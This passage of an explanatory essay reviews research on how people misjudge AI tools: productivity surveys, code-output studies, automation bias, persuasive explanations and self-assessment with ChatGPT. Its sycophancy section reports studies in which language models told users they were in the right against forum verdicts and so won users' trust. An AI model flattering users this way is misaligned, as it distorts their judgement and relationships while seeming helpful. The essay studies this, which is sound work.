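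The same thing can happen within what looks like a single task. METR criticises Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found time savings of 80% on the requests people made to Claude and applied them to whole categories of work, such as preparing memos. But people probably bring Claude the memos that suit it, and may write more memos of that kind because Claude is available.

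### When the ordering fails

Cunningham and Whitfill's proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. It also assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value. To do that, they need to know how much AI speeds up each task, but METR points out that in practice they rely on their own estimates.

Suppose that AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves time into pull requests. An eight-hour day might now produce two documents and seven pull requests. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%, because the old mix would take six hours. The uplift on new tasks is only 12.5%, because the new mix would have taken nine hours without AI. The value of the day has fallen by 6%, from 4 to √14 ≈ 3.74. The engineer's wrong impression of speed has made the tool harmful, even though it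 saves time on half of the engineer's work.

METR lists other reasons why the ordering might fail. People may use a tool that doesn't help them yet because they want to learn it. It is hard to give them incentives to maximise their productivity. There is also no standard way to divide a day into tasks, so two people could record the same day and calculate different uplifts.

### What technical workers report

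From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for each of three questions about value. One of these asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

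METR had expected the speed uplift to be higher than the value uplift, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI speeds up nothing else, the speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website is worth very little.

So people do give lower figures when asked about value, much as Koriat's learners allowed for forgetting once he asked them about it. The lower figures may still be inaccurate, because respondents have to estimate a counterfactual, and two of the value questions, which METR had designed to yield equivalent answers, yielded noticeably different ones. Respondents put their value uplift at 2x at the time of the survey and 1.3x for March 2025, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3x is consistent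 with what programmers in its early-2025 trial believed, but those programmers were slower with AI, so the match is not evidence that either group was right.

Seven people gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't fit its own sense of what AI agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It knew too little about the other two to judge. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, which are likely to have the largest errors, so they are weak evidence of how far off a typical answer of 1.4x or 2x might be.

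METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible explanations:

- The staff know about its earlier findings on misjudged speedups and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about those findings and have corrected too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They are less able to move their time to the tasks where AI adds most value.

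METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, learning about other people's errors can improve a person's own estimate. But the survey can't distinguish a good correction from an excessive one, because nobody measured the value of the work. If the staff do different work, their answers and everyone else's could all be accurate.

The sample is another reason for caution, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it more than most, or have unusual views. METR still thinks such surveys are useful, because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. They can also provide data on things that would be hard to study otherwise. Benchmarks and controlled trials have limitations too, such as test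 tasks that don't resemble people's jobs. For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value a company's employees produce, since they may give less biased answers than the employees.

### From code written to software released

Counting finished output avoids relying on anyone's impression. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. It combined public records of their activity with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, and covered three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code under the developer's supervision; and agents that carry out tasks on their own.

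Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and people tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The researchers then compared how the two developers' output changed in each pair, relative to before the adoption date. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

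| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so no single group experienced the full 180% increase. The column for supervised agents is a cleaner comparison and shows the same pattern. Commits more than doubled, while releases rose by a fifth.

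Busy spells can't explain much of this. When the researchers applied the same method to two coding tools that don't use AI, they found no lasting effect on commits for one and a 23% effect for the other. The figures for releases are less reliable because they leave out everyone who released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. That excludes most of the developers, including any who released their first program thanks to AI.

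Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the output of the current stage grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

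Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. As A grows without limit, G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, which means that even an endless supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The researchers call the model highly stylised, so the existence of a ceiling matters more than its exact value.

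The number of releases doesn't measure value either, since a release may fix one error or contain a year's work. The researchers therefore looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies build for internal use, where much of the value of AI-written code could lie.

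### How large the gain in value could still be

A large increase in output can bring a large gain in value, even if value grows much less than output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to estimate the true gain with a formula like the one in METR's example. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies the value of the research by √8, or about 2.8.

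Kwa then considers why this estimate could be too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and correcting for a plausible amount of padding lowers his estimate to roughly 2x. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. He settles on about 2.5x. This is his personal view, and others at METR dispute it. He calculated the figure from a model, since nobody measured the value of the research.

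His figure is much higher than a 30% rise in releases would suggest. Anthropic's researchers are an unusual group with newer tools, which may explain part of the difference. The two models also treat saved time differently. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed when calculating how much of a gain gets through, whereas Kwa assumes that researchers move their time to wherever it adds most value. When coding becomes faster, the bottleneck eases if people spend the saved hours on reviewing and testing, but not if they spend them on more code.

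Anthropic could not tell from its 2025 survey where its staff's saved time was going, but Marta can check her own calendar. If the chatbot saves her 24 minutes on a summary and she uses them to make two slide decks, the summary was faster, but she has gained only the decks.

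## Judging whether the tool's answers are right

Marta's summaries are less useful if they contain mistakes, however quickly she produces them. She has caught only a few errors in several months of using the chatbot, so she thinks it is nearly always right. But the number of errors she catches depends on how well she checks as well as on how accurate the chatbot is.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, for example if Marta copies a wrong figure from the chatbot's draft. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, for example if she asks the chatbot to list the objections in a consultation document and doesn't notice that it left one out.

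*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares how people perform in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not completely reliable, but said that the gauges and the map always were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

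Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although other information on the same screen contradicted those instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid still did more good than harm. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses, and students without it gave about 72. That gain of 11 outweighed the six or so errors that came from relying on the aid. A student who felt the aid improved their accuracy was therefore probably right overall. But the students who believed this most strongly also missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of the wrong instructions (0.59).

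*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, calls the bias weak when people don't check easily available evidence against the machine's answer, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. People with the weak form never see the evidence, so they have no reason to think worse of the tool.

They may also believe they check more than they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulation before which experimenters reminded pilots of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning system. During the flight, the system falsely reported a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Marta's belief that she always checks the important figures is similarly weak evidence that she does.

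*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes these errors to how people divide their attention. People doing several things at once shift attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This is often sensible, because there is usually no error to find. Sometimes they look at information that contradicts the machine but don't take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey find the problem in both experts and novices, and conclude that simple practice doesn't remove it.

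This account fits the flight experiment fairly well, because following the target took constant attention. But students with the aid did not follow the target significantly better, as they should have if the aid had freed attention for that task. They also reported no less effort than the others. There is no sign that they used any attention they took away from the gauges elsewhere.

### Why a tool seems more accurate than it is

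Let e be the share of a tool's answers that are wrong, and d the share of those errors that the user notices. If the user never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, the error rate they perceive is

p = e × d

If 10 out of 100 chatbot answers are wrong and Marta notices three of the errors, she perceives an error rate of 3%. The other seven wrong answers go into her work.

The impression can then become even more favorable, because noticing fewer errors gives the user less reason to check. Suppose Marta's chatbot is always wrong 10% of the time. At first she checks carefully and notices 60% of the errors, so the chatbot seems to be wrong 6% of the time. That seems low enough for her to check less. She now notices only 30% of the errors, so the chatbot seems to be wrong 3% of the time, and she has a reason to check even less. When she notices only 10% of the errors, it seems to be wrong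 1% of the time. She may well think that the chatbot has improved, or that she has learned to use it, but its error rate hasn't changed.

A real improvement can also mislead her. If a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but its errors are subtler and she notices only 20% of them instead of 60%, the error rate she perceives falls from 6% to 1%. The share of answers that are wrong without her noticing, e × (1 − d), stays at 4%, so just as many errors get into her summaries as before.

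People don't always perceive too few errors, however. The aid in the flight experiment announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but students put both figures at about 81 or 82%. One reason may be that the experimenters had warned them. People may also remember a machine's failures better than its successes, or take some correct output for an error. If f is the share of right answers that a user wrongly thinks are wrong, the formula becomes

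p = e × d + (1 − e) × f

With an accurate tool, even a small f matters, because there are so many right answers to doubt. If Marta notices 30% of the errors but also wrongly doubts 8% of the right answers, a true error rate of 10% looks to her like 10.2%. Her impression of the chatbot's accuracy is almost correct, even though she misses seven errors out of ten.

The differences between students do fit the formula. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions had followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. The students who made the most errors tended to think best of the aid, presumably because they had noticed fewer of its failures. Skitka concludes in the text of the report that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations show the opposite, because they use the share of failures that students estimated.

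### What knowing the subject changes

The more you know about a subject, the more of a tool's errors you notice. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, an expert who notices 80% of the errors will see it fail 8% of the time, while a beginner who notices 10% of them will see it fail 1% of the time. The beginner will then recommend the tool more warmly, with less reason to. Similarly, if a chatbot is wrong equally often about housing policy and tax law, someone who knows housing policy well and tax law badly will find it more reliable on tax.

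In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The researchers chose the problems so that half of the answers were wrong. People rated how well they knew each problem, judged whether the AI's answer was right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

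Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution immediately judged 80% of answers correctly and had a false trust rate of 29%. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged only 47% correctly, and half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Those who said they could not solve it did about equally badly. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so these two groups would have done as well by tossing a coin. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that general familiarity with a subject isn't enough to judge an answer without being able to work it out.

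Experts may not check enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

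Three other doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the loss fell entirely on the three altered cases, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores there was about 28 points per case.

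Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. But no group worked without ChatGPT, and on the altered cases one group had correct advice and the other had wrong advice. Some of the difference must come from the correct advice helping, and the trial can't separate that from the harm of the wrong advice. It does show that trained doctors who were free to ignore the recommendations did not catch enough of the errors to make up for them.

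### Explanations, length and flattery

Someone who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by other features, such as whether the chatbot gives reasons. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these features affected 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

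People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations and sources each also made people more confident in their final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are one way users might discover an error, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can make them less likely to notice the error.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. They assigned 25 people to each of the groups in the table.

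| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

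People who saw arguments for the answer accepted 66% of all answers, so they judged a tool that was wrong half the time to be wrong about a third of the time. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The model's full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it did inform them a little. One-sided arguments made people accept only about four percentage points more of the wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers.

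After each problem, people also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers were right when people found the reasoning helpful, compared with about 44% when they didn't. That difference was too small to justify such a large gap in acceptance. People correctly judged whether the answer was right only 56% of the time when the reasoning seemed helpful, and 67% of the time when it seemed unhelpful.

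People found the one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other type of explanation, at 83%. Another model, given only the answer to defend, wrote these arguments afterwards. They could not have shown how the first model reached its answer, so people's sense of having understood the AI came from reading a good argument.

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations also hid a fault that people could in principle have spotted. The researchers had AI systems answer questions about pictures, half of which had been converted to greyscale. They used only pictures that the systems had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour and did not know that the systems had been given some in grey. They rated how competent each system was, and whether it could recognise colours, shapes and materials.

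One system, given a grey version of a summer scene, answered that the season was autumn because the trees were green and the grass was dry, though it had no information about the colour of the trees. The researchers had expected explanations like this to help people realise that the system couldn't detect colour, but explanations generally raised people's ratings of its competence, whether or not it had received the picture in colour. These were small, specialised systems, far weaker than current chatbots, so the experiment is evidence about how people read explanations, not about how often today's tools go wrong.

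The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw answers from three language models and judged how likely each was to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. A further experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

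The study's design may partly explain the general overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have been too confident even without misjudging the explanations. This doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length separately. A user who asks for a fuller answer may therefore feel surer of it even though it is no more likely to be right.

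People also rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer the opposite in 51% of cases.

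The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model set up either to flatter them or not. People who talked to the flattering model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and imagined themselves in that person's place. They also rated flattering answers about 9% higher.

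In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the flattering answers at least went against a common opinion. Nobody decided who was right in the real conflicts, and some of the people whom the model reassured may have deserved it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that flattery changes people's judgement than that flattery makes it worse. Either way, people gave high ratings partly because the model agreed with them. If the chatbot tells Marta that her draft is good, she should give little weight to her feeling that the feedback was good. Errors in advice about a personal conflict or a piece of writing are also especially hard to notice, because there is no answer key to check the advice against.

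### Giving up on a tool too soon

People can also react too strongly to the errors they do notice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Before choosing, different groups saw forecasts from the model, the person, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

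Later experiments narrowed this finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people usually gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters were an exception, giving the algorithm's advice less weight, and their accuracy suffered. The studies are compatible because the people who gave the algorithm's advice more weight had generally not just seen it fail. Together, they suggest that people start out fairly willing to rely on a machine but become too reluctant once they see it make mistakes.

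Sieker and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues with a similar result for language systems, in which a few confident wrong answers damaged users' trust, which recovered only slowly.

Users are put off only by the errors they notice, so they may abandon a tool over an obvious slip in arithmetic and keep another that often misreads documents in ways that are hard to see. Whether to keep a tool should also depend on how many errors the user would make without it. In the flight experiment, students who worked without the aid got 84 out of 100 events right, compared with 89 for those who had it. A student who noticed the aid's failures and switched it off would probably have done worse.

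Those students also show that people can trust a tool too little overall and still trust a particular answer too much. They thought the aid was wrong about three times as often as it actually was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Deciding to trust the chatbot less in general will not help Marta much unless it changes what she does with each answer.

### Which checks help

Telling people to check a tool's answers is not enough. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task with the aid, either alone or in pairs. With the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could check the aid's instructions, students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who were told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction didn't help, and neither did having a second person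 watch the screen. Students did better when their training covered omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, following 2.59 of the wrong instructions.

That is still 43%, and nothing in the experiment reduced how many unannounced events students missed. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, and conclude from their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Reading about the bias may make a user somewhat better at rejecting bad advice, but there is little reason to expect it to help them notice what a tool leaves out.

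Changes to the answer itself look more promising. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but the evidence for this is thinner because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. Many wrong answers come with consistent explanations, so a lack of contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

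Asking the tool for arguments for and against its answer may also help. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and still accepted more right ones than people who saw the answer alone. The benefit was greatest among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, who judged 64% of answers correctly instead of 47%. Among people who said they already knew the solution, accuracy was lower with the two-sided arguments, at 62% compared with 80%. These groups were small, but a person who can work out the answer should probably do so before reading the chatbot's arguments.

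Steyvers and colleagues improved people's judgements of AI models' answers by rewording the explanations that came with them. They measured how much probability a model gave to its own answer and made the explanation sound unsure when that probability was low. People's confidence then matched the models' accuracy better, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users can't easily do this themselves. They can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but Steyvers and colleagues note that such statements of confidence have proved less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

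None of these methods catches omissions, because an objection that the chatbot left out has no source to open and no argument to weigh. The students who had no aid, and so had to watch the gauges themselves, caught nearly all of the unannounced events. Marta can do something similar by reading a few sections of the consultation document and listing the objections before she looks at the chatbot's list. If she picks those sections at random rather than for their difficulty, she can also estimate how much the chatbot misses, and the estimate won't depend on how closely she usually checks.

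## Judging one's own performance with the tool

Users judge how well a whole job went, as well as judging individual answers. When Marta finishes a summary, she may feel that she got nearly everything in it right. That judgement covers both her work and the chatbot's. Researchers can check such judgements by giving people a test with an answer key.

### Twenty law-school problems

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Their paper is titled *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, and its journal version is titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Participants worked next to a chat window running ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

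Participants using AI solved an average of 12.98 problems and thought they had solved 16.50. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in a study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. That group averaged 9.45. Fernandes and colleagues report a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, but both figures are about 3.5. The average estimate was higher than the best score anyone achieved, 16.

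People also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would have solved on its own. They guessed about 18 on average, but ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They were about as wrong about the tool as about themselves, and the two errors may largely be the same error. In response to a closing question, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. When people who work this way judge their own performance, they are mostly judging the chatbot's accuracy.

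Participants judged how much ChatGPT helped them more accurately than they judged their scores. After the test, they thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, which implies a gain of 4.9. The real gain, measured against the norm group, was about 3.5. They overestimated both their aided and unaided scores, so part of the error cancelled out in the difference. Before the test, they had expected a gain of 4.3, so working through 20 problems with the tool made their estimate slightly less accurate.

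### One participant's bias and resolution

If Clara, an invented participant, estimates that she got 17 answers right but got 13, her bias is 17 − 13 = +4. This number doesn't measure whether she knows which answers are likely to be wrong. Fernandes and colleagues tested that by also asking people, after each problem, how confident they were in their answer.

David, another invented person, has the same estimate and score as Clara. Each is 95% confident in ten answers and 75% confident in ten others.

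| Confidence | Clara: right | Clara: wrong | David: right | David: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| **75%** | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | 13 | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Both have an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 65%, so both are overconfident by 20 percentage points. To compare their resolution, take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, of which there are 13 × 7 = 91. Count one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point for a tie, then divide by the number of pairs:

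Clara: (54 + ½ × 33) ÷ 91 ≈ 0.77

David: (18 + ½ × 45) ÷ 91 ≈ 0.45

Researchers call this figure the AUC, short for "area under the curve". A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. If Clara rechecks the ten answers she is less sure of, she will look at six of her seven errors. If David does the same, he will look at three of his, slightly fewer than he would expect from picking ten answers at random.

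The real participants had an average AUC of 0.62. Their average confidence was 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, so feeling certain was only weak evidence that an answer was right. For about one person in seven, confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though each person gave only 20 answers, so some of them may just have been unlucky.

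### Whether ChatGPT caused the overconfidence

The norm group in the first study overestimated its score by only 1.4 points, which suggests that ChatGPT makes people overconfident. But Jansen and colleagues had recruited that group years earlier on a different website, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with its own unaided group. They recruited 500 people, had half of them use ChatGPT, and promised everyone a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate of their score. In the end, they paid everyone the bonus. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

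| Group | People | Score out of 20 | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm group, no AI** | 3,543 | 9.45 | 10.86 | 1.41 |
| **Study 1, ChatGPT** | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| **Study 2, no AI** | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |
| **Study 2, ChatGPT** | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |

In the second study, people without AI overestimated their score by as much as people with it, and their resolution was the same, with an AUC of 0.61 compared with 0.62. The two unaided groups solved almost the same number of problems, but their overestimates differed by 2.5 points, which is more than the difference that seemed to be due to ChatGPT in the first study.

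The second study also has flaws as an experiment. Fernandes and colleagues split the sample into two groups but don't say whether they did so at random. They also excluded 43 people from the unaided group and only five from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the people who rushed judged their own scores differently from the others, excluding them could have changed the comparison.

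A better argument that ChatGPT harms self-assessment starts with the unaided group, where people with high scores overestimated their performance less than people with low scores. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 points, so one might have expected the overestimate to shrink. It didn't, but self-assessment didn't get worse either, which fits the phrase "none the wiser" in the journal title.

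*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners doing biology tasks on a computer were badly overconfident whether or not they had a language model. When they said they were 100% sure, their average accuracy was roughly 45% with the model and 35% without it. The model therefore brought their confidence somewhat closer to their accuracy.

The evidence that AI causes people to overestimate their performance is weak. People overestimate how well they do on hard tests with or without an AI tool. Marta should doubt her feeling that a summary went well, but she had the same reason to doubt such feelings before she used a chatbot.

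In the second study, both groups greatly overestimated their scores, but the difference between their estimates was close to the real difference in performance. The ChatGPT group's estimates were 3.5 points higher than the unaided group's, and its scores were 3.6 points higher. The participants didn't make this comparison themselves, but it shows that their overestimates alone are not evidence that people exaggerate how much ChatGPT helps them.

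### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

In 1999 the psychologists Kruger and Dunning reported that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. They argued that the skills needed to solve a problem are often also needed to notice a wrong solution, so weak performers can't see how weak they are. Fernandes and colleagues report that this Dunning–Kruger effect "ceased to exist" when people used ChatGPT. Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also says that it vanishes.

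In the plain averages, however, the pattern is still there. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the second, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated significantly more than the highest-scoring quarter, with or without ChatGPT. The claim that the effect disappeared depends on a statistical model, which in simplified form is

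actual share correct = Φ(θ)

estimated share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, b is an optimism that everyone in the group shares, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. σ describes how much people's estimates understate the real differences between them. Estimates reflect those differences in full when σ is 1, but weak and strong performers give more similar estimates than they should when it is larger. The researchers call the result a Dunning–Kruger effect only when σ is above 1 and b is positive.

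In the first study, σ was 1.78 for the norm group and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1. The pattern in the averages flattened but did not vanish. What remains could come from shared optimism alone, because people near the top of the scale have little room to overestimate.

Psychologists also disagree about how much we can learn about self-knowledge from the original pattern. If everyone who took the test estimated their score at 14, those who got 8 would overestimate by six points and those who got 16 would underestimate by two, although nobody would have more insight than anyone else. Luck adds to the pattern, because someone who guesses badly on a few problems scores below their skill level, and their sensible estimate then looks like overconfidence. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical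 Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, stress the limits of the scale, since a person who scores near zero has almost no room to underestimate.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tried to separate these explanations. In their study, 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more on which they rated their confidence. Measuring skill on separate puzzles removed most of the effect of luck. Less skilled people still overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of −0.43 between skill and overestimation. But they were less confident than skilled people, as they should have been. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information. This difference did not explain why they overestimated more. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic effect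 is a statistical artefact.

Jansen and colleagues, using much larger samples, reached a different conclusion. They compared a model in which everyone is equally good at recognising their own errors with one in which weaker performers are worse at it. The second model fitted the data better on both the logic problems and a grammar test. Both teams therefore agree that weak performers find it harder to spot their errors, but disagree about whether that difficulty produces the famous pattern.

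Another reason the pattern could flatten with ChatGPT is that people's scores became more alike. In the first study, 136 of the 246 people scored 14, 15 or 16. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware, in which case the flattening wouldn't mean that anyone had become better at judging themselves. For a user, the disputed pattern matters less than the fact that both strong and weak performers with ChatGPT thought they had done better than they had. This means that being good at a task doesn't make someone's estimate of their performance reliable.

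### People who know more about AI

People in the first study, and those in the ChatGPT group in the second, filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy that covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, but did not score any higher. Critical appraisal and practical application were more weakly correlated with overestimation. Across the two studies, the four correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, and only one was statistically significant.

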